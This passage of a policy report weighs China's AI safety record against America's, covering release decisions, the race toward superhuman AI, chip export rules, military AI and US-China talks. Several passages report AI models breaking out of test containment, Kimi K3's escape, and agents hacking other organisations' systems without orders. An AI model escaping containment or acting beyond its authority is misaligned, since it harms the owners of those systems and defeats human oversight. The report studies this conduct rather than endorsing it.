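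Chinese companies consider revenue as well as safety risks when deciding whether to release a model openly. Technicians at Moonshot said that its researchers favoured open models while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. ByteDance publishes only some of its models. If Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed, the world may be safer, but that alone would not be evidence that they had become more cautious.

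### Worse conduct, or less disclosure?

American laboratories had more serious known incidents than Chinese ones in 2026, but they also did more to slow development and restrict access to their models. In July and August, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot reached the live internet during tests meant to contain them, and the three American companies' models attacked other firms' systems, Last Week in AI reports. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model because the model was getting better at hacking, and on 18 August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a lasting requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.AI's restriction ended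 after two weeks.

The incidents are hard to compare because American companies disclose more. OpenAI gave a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in at a security conference, and the attack had a victim that could report it. An American security firm made K3's escape public. If a Chinese company's agents had caused trouble in a private test, outsiders might never have heard of it. The lack of known attacks by Chinese agents is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese companies contain them better.

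Missing test results are equally ambiguous. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, lists which biological and chemical tests developers ran, how they set them up, how people scored on the same tasks, and where the results appear. American developers publish much of this when they launch a model. Because the comparison relies on published documents, it counts against companies that publish nothing, even if they ran the same tests privately. Chinese companies run some tests whose results outsiders never see, including the CAC's compulsory ones, but those largely skip weapons and hacking, so they are no substitute for the missing results.

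When a company does not publish its test results, other developers cannot learn from them, and customers cannot tell whether its model is fit for a hospital or a power company. Outsiders can fairly criticise Chinese developers for this without assuming that they never ran the tests.

Outsiders who tested the models directly found some faults that an unpublished safety report would not excuse. Moonshot published K3's weights although American and British evaluators had just reported that its safeguards did not stop offensive hacking. Tencent and ByteDance released models that refused far fewer harmful biology questions than earlier versions had. CAICT got attack code from Chinese coding models in about a third of its attempts.

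Open weights make such tests much easier. Anyone with enough computing power can examine GLM-5.3 for months, remove its refusals and publish the results, while outside testers can study a closed American model only as far as its developer allows. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about how Chinese models behave. But they know much less about Chinese companies' internal decisions, such as whether anyone at Moonshot argued for holding K3 back, than about those of American companies.

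## Whether China is racing to build superhuman AI

A Chinese company could test every release carefully and still be rushing to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work. When Americans say that China is racing them, they could mean that it wants to spread AI through its economy quickly, match the best foreign models, or build superhuman AI before anyone else does.

Adoption targets would suggest a race to spread AI. Chinese models that appear within months of American ones and score about as well would suggest an effort to keep up. Evidence of an attempt to be first would include a stated goal of getting there first, huge training runs, computing power moved from paying customers to research, and AI systems used to design their successors.

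### Spreading AI through the economy

The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 focuses on adopting AI in factories, hospitals, schools, consumer products and government. According to Mint, the plan calls for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new-generation intelligent devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. That is a very fast schedule, but a phone with a built-in assistant or a program that schedules deliveries would presumably count towards the targets, and neither needs a model much better than today's.

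Singer and colleagues describe China's priorities since DeepSeek's January 2025 breakthrough in similar terms: economic growth, wider use of AI at home, and self-sufficiency in everything from chips to applications. Local officials have their own reasons to support these priorities. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders are assessed on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. These leaders offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to senior officials, but because they are assessed partly on jobs, they have little to gain from AI that could replace most workers.

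Fast adoption has its own dangers, since a bank that rushes to adopt AI agents may install faulty ones. Revenue from adoption could also fund larger models, though so far it has not funded much. Graylin found that Chinese customers spend money on AI video but very little on text assistants, so a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from abroad.

### Keeping up with American models

Stanford counted 35 notable Chinese models and 59 American ones in 2025, but this count does not measure how good the best ones were. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford judged that the performance gap had "effectively closed", Mint reports. In July 2026 the Washington think tank CSIS described Chinese models as "only months, not years" behind.

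That summer's releases seemed to support both judgements. *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Chinese developers released five strong models in eight weeks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max appeared to match or beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on leading benchmarks. The Chinese models were also far cheaper. On one complex task set by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.03 to run and Fable 5 cost $3.15.

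Government testers found a wider gap. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, and distillation copies selected skills better than general ability, so popular tests probably make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

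Some Chinese executives were pessimistic at the start of the year. In Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US*, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.AI, said the gap "may actually be widening". But Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could catch up in three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The summer's models came sooner than Yao expected, but they do not refute Lin's estimate, which was about overtaking the Americans through fundamental breakthroughs.

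A developer behind the leader can learn from the leader's published work and train on its models' outputs, so staying a few months behind costs much less than leading. China's close pursuit is therefore weak evidence that it is trying to be first. The small gap still matters for safety, because a developer eight months behind will reach any dangerous ability about eight months after the leader.

### Who says they want superhuman AI

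Alibaba has been the most explicit about superhuman AI. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech about artificial superintelligence at the company's annual conference. ChinaTalk (2025) described the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea, and contrasted it with the industry's usual cautious talk of AI as a tool. According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu said AGI would free people from 80 percent of routine work, while superintelligence would surpass human intelligence and create "super scientists" and "super engineers".

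A year later, Alibaba was already training Qwen 4 and expected the Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of its current flagship. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres* reports that Wu again named superintelligence as the goal. He also said the Qwen team had made "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement, in which models find their own weaknesses, design experiments and generate data to train on.

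Wu did not say how much of this work the models do without people. American and Chinese developers already use models to write training data, so his claim could describe anything from routine practice to a serious attempt to automate research. Still, he made it only eight days after TC260 published its new safety framework, which raises concerns about self-improving AI. Alibaba had helped with the previous edition.

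Few companies would pay for a model as large as Qwen 5 if they only wanted to put assistants in phones. Size alone will not make it superhuman, however, since more parameters do not guarantee better reasoning.

Other developers also aim at AGI but talk less about superintelligence. In January Tang called on Chinese companies to stop "meaningless internal competition" and "represent China to push AGI further for the world". DeepSeek is adding images and other media to its models because it thinks AGI requires them, according to Graylin and colleagues. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that ByteDance's executives are interested in models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Yao's stated plans for Tencent were more commercial. He wanted its assistant to draw on users' chat histories in WeChat, the company's messaging app, though he also urged the industry to work on long-term memory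 and models that teach themselves.

Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. He thinks the contrast with American talk of godlike machines causes misunderstanding. But the more modest definition offers little reassurance about safety, because AI research is human work, and an AI that met the definition could help build its successor.

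No publicly known national plan sets a target or a date for superhuman AI. AI Plus sets targets for AI use, and Xi has told officials to win "superiority" in AI but has not said that this means superintelligence. Kristy Loke and Graylin argue that by emphasizing openness, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months in frontier models would be decisive. If the Chinese government believed such a lead would be decisive, it would have a strong reason to stop companies from publishing their best models, but it has so far let them publish.

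The state is still helping to pay for the attempt to build AGI. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that its valuation depends partly on expected long-term government support. China therefore owns part of a company that wants to build AGI, though it has not publicly made AGI a national goal. A secret state programme is possible, but it would need many more advanced chips than China has.

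### Money and computing power

Chinese companies are spending heavily on AI, though less than American companies. Tencent and Alibaba together invested about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) in AI infrastructure and equipment in one quarter of 2026, Huxiu reports. Alibaba also planned to sell new shares worth 80 billion Hong Kong dollars (about $10 billion) to pay for more. Specialist developers such as Moonshot have no other large business to support them, so they depend on investors. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

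DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to be in a particular hurry. In a widely circulated record of a meeting with investors, he said he would like to spend the company's new money within half a year if possible. DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan and was seeking as much again. Nothing in the record suggests that he wants to go slowly, though it is unofficial and not a signed plan, and he may have wanted to impress the investors.

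The gap in revenue between American and Chinese AI developers is much wider than the gap between their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of more than $100 billion a year at current rates, while DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot together have about $2 billion. With more revenue, the American companies can pay for more failed experiments. These figures exclude Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which can fund AI from their other businesses.

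In January, Chinese executives said that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's, according to The Decoder. That range is too wide to be a measurement, and the executives had an interest in stressing their shortage. But Lin's account of the shortage's effects fits the other evidence. He said that OpenAI devotes a huge amount of computing power to research on its next models, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources".

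American export controls are a large part of the reason. Chinese practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the best international ones, and engineers lose more time adapting models to them. Huawei compensates by linking weaker chips together. Its Atlas 950 system makes up to 8,192 of them work like one large computer. Alibaba plans to start mass-producing its own new chip in early 2027 and says a single cluster could contain up to 500,000.

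Until then, the leading developers still train largely on American chips. American rules already barred companies from sending the most advanced ones to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also cites Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

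### The November 2026 chip rule

On 16 November 2026 the American government moved to close this route with a rule that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and it applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can need authorisation if a data centre starts using them for such a customer.

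That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is very low for frontier training. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. The most heavily trained Chinese models have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so repeating that training would take just over two years. Less precise arithmetic could halve the time, but a model that took a year to train would still be outdated by the time it was released.

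The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), officials will consider applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

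China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Any government would probably object to such a rule, so the protest is weak evidence of what China wants the chips for.

The controls make China's pace very hard to interpret. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, China's defenders could attribute it to caution and American officials could attribute it to the rule, and the number and size of new models would not show which explanation was right. No Chinese model is yet known to have used 10²⁶ operations in training, but that is not evidence that Chinese developers chose to stay below that level.

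The controls may also hide how much Chinese developers want to grow. Z.AI and DeepSeek are both building data centres that will draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Alibaba wants its cloud business to pass 20 gigawatts worldwide by 2032. Wu said that global shortages of data centre equipment were limiting how fast Alibaba could expand, so American policy is not the only constraint on supply.

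### How China answered the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay on the pace of frontier AI development, which gave Chinese officials and companies a chance to say whether they wanted to slow down. He warned that groups of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and said that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to restrict China's use of data centres abroad.

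Two days later Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*). The commerce ministry said the essay showed that Washington was seeking "technological hegemony" in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The accusation was unfair to Washington, because Amodei runs a private company and President Trump had just denounced efforts to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy".

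The ministries were repeating an established position. In June, another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

Chinese commentators made a better argument. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Both points are true and explain why China would reject this plan, but not why neither ministry proposed fairer terms for both countries to slow down in its reply.

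Chinese companies mostly responded by continuing as before. They released 16 models in one month, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which cites Nikkei Asia. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on its V4.1 models rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. Moonshot closed a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion.

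The 16 releases are weaker evidence than they seem, since the companies must have begun training many of those models before Amodei wrote his essay. Wu announced Alibaba's plans ten days after the essay, but he needed announcements for his annual conference anyway. And one engineer does not speak for DeepSeek, let alone for the industry. Still, no leading Chinese developer is known to have offered to slow down, even on the condition that American companies did the same.

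### If chips became plentiful

The best way to tell whether China is holding back by choice or because it lacks chips is to ask what it would do with as many advanced chips as it wanted. China could get closer to having that many. Its own chips are improving, and Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell it Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

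| | If shortage was the main brake | If leaders had chosen caution | If adoption matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | Grow to American size as fast as companies can build | Grow only after safety tests, or stay below an official limit | Grow only as far as customers will pay for |
| Use of new chips | Mostly research and training | A large share for safety testing | Mostly running models for customers in China and abroad |
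| Regulators | Leave unreleased models alone | Require permission for the largest runs, and sometimes refuse it | Concentrate on agents in banks, hospitals and factories |

Companies' use of the computing power they could get fits the first column best. They trained frontier models on Blackwell chips rented abroad. Huxiu describes Kimi K3 as a change of course for Moonshot, which had relied on distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and now bet heavily on a much larger initial training run. DeepSeek wants to design its own chips. Lin's complaint suggests that Alibaba would also do more research if serving customers used less of its capacity.

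The government's published plans fit the third column. AI Plus would need enormous computing power to run agents for most of the population, so extra chips might go to factories and phones before a superintelligence project. But companies decide how to use most of their own chips, and AI Plus doesn't stop Alibaba from training Qwen 5.

There is little evidence for the second column. Z.AI's two-week delay and Moonshot's weakening of K3.1 Pro showed real restraint, but only in what the companies released. The proposed export limits would apply to models that leave China, not to training inside it. Graylin's contacts claim that developers cut corners on safety because they are short of computing power. If that is true, spending on safety tests should rise soon after plentiful new chips arrive.

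"Measured" therefore describes China's circumstances better than its aims or its means. The state's aims are measured in that it has not publicly set out to build superhuman AI, but it has set targets for adopting AI quickly. Alibaba says it wants superintelligence, and the leading developers spend money and use chips about as fast as they can get them. China is clearly racing to spread AI and to keep up with American models. Some of its companies are also trying to build superhuman AI, but they have little prospect of doing so first while the United States has so much more computing power.

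OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 showed restraint, because it had enough chips to continue. No Chinese developer is known to have stopped training a model because the model was becoming too dangerous. If one did so while it had chips to spare, that would be much stronger evidence of caution than slow progress under American export controls, however long that lasted.

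## Military AI and the talks with the United States

China's rules for chatbots do not cover its armed forces. The last of the five tests is whether China limits military use of AI, which has to be judged from purchasing records, official papers, votes at international meetings and talks with the United States.

### What the army buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes records of many of its routine purchases. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined about 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. The PLA was buying AI for drones and other autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, target recognition, electronic warfare, command systems, training simulations and maintenance. CSET estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment.

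CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts came from outside the traditional defence industry. This supports Remler's claim that the PLA benefits from civilian AI, but it doesn't show that the state forced any of them to help, since they may have wanted the business.

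The records are good evidence of intent, because officers rarely pay for a capability they don't want, and the contracts cover most of the stages of fighting a war. China's 2019 defence white paper, which forecast that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", is further evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

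A military contract does not show whether the product arrived, whether it worked, or what commanders allow it to do. Target-recognition software might mark vehicles on an analyst's screen or guide a missile with nobody watching, and a purchase notice could describe both uses in the same words. The most sensitive projects probably never appear in public records. Suppliers also have a reason to call ordinary software "intelligent" when the customer wants AI.

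CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of journal articles by Chinese defence experts and found that the experts worried about poor data, weak networks and systems that officers could not trust. These doubts could slow the PLA down, or could equally lead it to spend more on fixing the problems.

The American armed forces want military AI for many of the same purposes as China's, so buying it does not make China irresponsible by comparison. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to find possible targets in drone footage, dates from 2017. The desire for speed is more worrying, because a commander with ten seconds to approve a strike will usually accept the machine's recommendation. Liao expects mistakes of this kind to keep killing people until a catastrophe forces a rethink.

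### The weapons China would ban

In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not offer to stop developing them. The ban is also narrow because of how China defines the weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, it listed five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
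- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Most readers take this to mean that a weapon must meet all five conditions to be banned. A drone that circles over a battlefield for hours and attacks anything it identifies as a tank, without human approval, is lethal and acts alone. But it falls outside China's ban if its operators can recall it, it attacks only tanks, and its software does not change during the flight. Hardly any army would want a weapon that meets all five conditions, because it could attack the army's own troops. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks.

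China's paper calls the other weapons "acceptable" if people can suspend them at any time and if they comply with the law of war. These conditions are a sensible minimum, but being able to suspend a weapon helps little when the attack takes two seconds or the enemy has jammed the radio link.

American policy is no stricter. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but lets the armed forces decide what is appropriate, and it bans no class of autonomous weapon. The United States has also opposed a new treaty, while China says it would support a binding agreement once conditions are ripe. China risks little by offering this at present, because the Geneva talks work by consensus and any participant can block a deal.

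### Which texts each country accepted

China and the United States have made different choices on the main non-binding texts about military AI:

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration on responsible military use, 2023 | Did not endorse | Drafted and endorsed |
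| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Voted for |
| Blueprint for action, second summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Declaration, third summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Until 2024 the American record was clearly better by this measure. China's refusal in Seoul was especially hard to defend, because about 60 countries accepted the blueprint and it was not legally binding. The United States then gave up much of this advantage by not signing in A Coruña, where only 35 of the 85 countries present did. Signing is also a weak test of conduct, since a government can endorse principles and go on buying the same weapons. The United States had an obvious interest in basing its own declaration on principles that its forces already claimed to follow.

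In China's latest arms-control white paper, published in November 2025, the State Council Information Office asks all countries to be prudent and responsible with military AI and to keep weapons under human control. It also opposes using AI to seek absolute military superiority, an objection that Chinese diplomats usually direct at the United States. The paper contains no limit that an outsider could check, such as a commitment by the PLA not to deploy a certain type of drone.

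### The nuclear statement of November 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese raised American restrictions on technology. They held no second round while President Biden was in office. But six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

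This was a change for China. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in the spring of 2024. China did so before the end of the year, which is some evidence that persistent talks can change its position, at least when it has to give up little.

The Lima statement required little of either country because it covers only the final decision. If an AI system monitoring satellite images wrongly reported a missile attack, and a leader with a few minutes to respond ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision, as the two presidents promised. The blueprint that China had declined in Seoul two months earlier was broader, calling for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The Lima statement also has no inspections, and it is hard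 to see what inspectors would look for, since software that recommends a launch could resemble software that carries one out.

### The agreement of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that chip export controls were kept out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks. It was the first under the trade mechanism, since the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva two years before.

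Trump and Xi approved the plan at their summit in Washington that week. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced in a fact sheet a dialogue on "risks and benefits" that would meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the same two outcomes in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The main difference was the White House's use of "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI.

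Both governments put this agreement in writing, which makes it firmer than anything from their next summit. It also has a practical purpose. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same report, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The scenario is fairly realistic, because OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems without anyone ordering them to.

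Trade officials run the dialogue. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, but neither leads an agency that tests models or responds to cyberattacks. Having trade officials in charge also makes it easier for either side to use safety as leverage in bargaining over tariffs or chips, which Sheehan would refuse to do.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and talked for about an hour. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted China's use of chips in foreign data centres. There are three public versions of what the two leaders agreed about AI.

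Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted by Rediff (2026). The Chinese readout did not mention particular limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out.

Trump's account is also general, but it concerns regulation. He told reporters on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He had earlier told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the regulations would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).

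Only Bessent's version is about war. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He then reworded this, saying that "no major military operation" should be launched without a human involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

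These three wordings would have different effects. A rule about any military decision would apply to a drone choosing which truck to hit, but under a rule about launching major operations, a general could approve an invasion and then let thousands of drones pick their own targets. Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

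VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement released after the talks, and the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked about it. The summit did produce a joint declaration by Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The United States and China therefore had an opportunity to publish any wording they had agreed on military AI.

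Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, despite China's silence. China has said for years that weapons should remain under human control, so Xi could have agreed with Trump without changing any Chinese policy. For the same reason, the agreement is weak evidence of restraint. It would be much stronger evidence if China's foreign ministry repeated Bessent's words, or if the PLA published a rule on which decisions need a human.

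American conduct since September gives China little reason to be the first to limit its military AI. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled secretary of war, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability in military AI have not passed, Frudd reports. Bessent said in the CNBC interview that the United States "must stay ahead".

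### Has the dialogue met again?

It is hard to establish whether the dialogue has held its promised November session. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn.

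On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but their meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade and other disputes, so it was not a technical exchange about testing.

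The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that a separate session would take place on 27 November, and that He and Bessent had chaired the first one in September. No other outlet is known to have confirmed the date. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month, in a caption to an essay by Gilad Abiri. Neither government is known to have since announced that the session took place or who attended.

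The incident channel does not appear to be working yet either. In September the two governments said they would "establish" it. By the time of the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said they had agreed in principle to explore such a channel, and that its scope and operation were unclear. The weaker wording may only reflect a reporter's caution, but no official has announced that the channel is open.

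The governments also have not published a definition of an "incident". The investor Stephen Wu asked whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. If the definition covered only AI that escapes its developer's control, the governments might use the channel, because reporting an accident is less embarrassing than admitting to an attack. Under a broader definition, they could end up using it to trade accusations about Chinese hackers and American spies. A channel that depends on each government's goodwill also will not help if a company hides the incident from its own government.

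Abiri suggests that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. China's compulsory tests largely omit hacking and weapons, so Chinese negotiators, like the Americans, would have to accept new obligations for their own companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, expects nothing on the scale of an arms-control treaty for the foreseeable future. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University judges the summits by a more modest standard, whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements. The AI agreement had not yet met that standard in late November.

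### China's plans for global governance

China has been more active in proposing global rules. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, and for United Nations discussions about an international body to govern it. It opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. It also calls on the major powers to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

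The action plan of July 2025 turned these principles into 13 points, among them shared infrastructure, open-source cooperation, common technical standards and help for developing countries. The plan is almost entirely about civilian AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference in Shanghai, and the organization now has its headquarters in the city.

Much of this can be read as honest cooperation. Most countries have no advanced AI industry and little influence over the companies that do, so the offer of training, open models and a vote is worth something to them. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the UN General Assembly, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. Washington now rejects the idea of global rules. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes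 "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

China may instead want a system in which it has more influence and the United States has less. Beijing chose the new organisation's location, and its commerce ministry has promised members easier access to Chinese AI exports. If other countries accepted China's opposition to monopolies and exclusive groups, American chip controls would look illegitimate. An equal right to develop AI is also an odd principle for a government that fears dangerous AI, because it encourages more countries to build AI systems.

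Both readings are probably correct, and the United States uses similar methods. In November 2026 it signed a declaration with nine partners to protect sensitive AI technology and infrastructure. Mao Ning responded that no one should form "small circles" in AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). Many governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. United Daily News reports that Australia signed the declaration and, the same month, agreed to an AI dialogue with China that will cover safety, governance and applications.

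A bid for influence can still make the world safer if it produces rules that bind the country making it. China's proposals have not yet produced such rules. The initiative and the action plan do not limit what Chinese laboratories may train, and the new organisation is not known to have any power to inspect them.

The same gap exists for weapons. China and the Netherlands recently issued a joint statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, which cites the South China Morning Post. Huang Jing, a professor in Shanghai, called the statement a very positive sign. But China had already declined to endorse three non-binding texts on the subject, most recently in February 2026. A treaty covering the kind of drones the PLA is trying to buy would require China to give up something it wants, and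 China has not yet proposed one.

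## How much of the world's AI research Chinese researchers do

How China handles AI risk matters more to other countries if Chinese researchers do much of the world's AI research. The best recent count, based on the careers of 10,280 authors at the field's leading conference in 2025, suggests that they do. More than half had a first degree from China, and about 70 percent of those worked there. Other measures of China's share of the world total range from less than a fifth to almost three quarters.

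### The Carnegie China study

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, published the count in September 2026 in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. They studied the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. That year it accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors.

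Ma and Yang followed 40 percent of these authors from first degree to current employer. They used career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that AI coding tools helped process the records and people checked the results.

The study defines a Chinese-origin researcher as someone whose undergraduate degree is from China, whatever their citizenship. It uses the degree because authors don't report their nationality, but this misclassifies some people. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for example, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so she would count as American.

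| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

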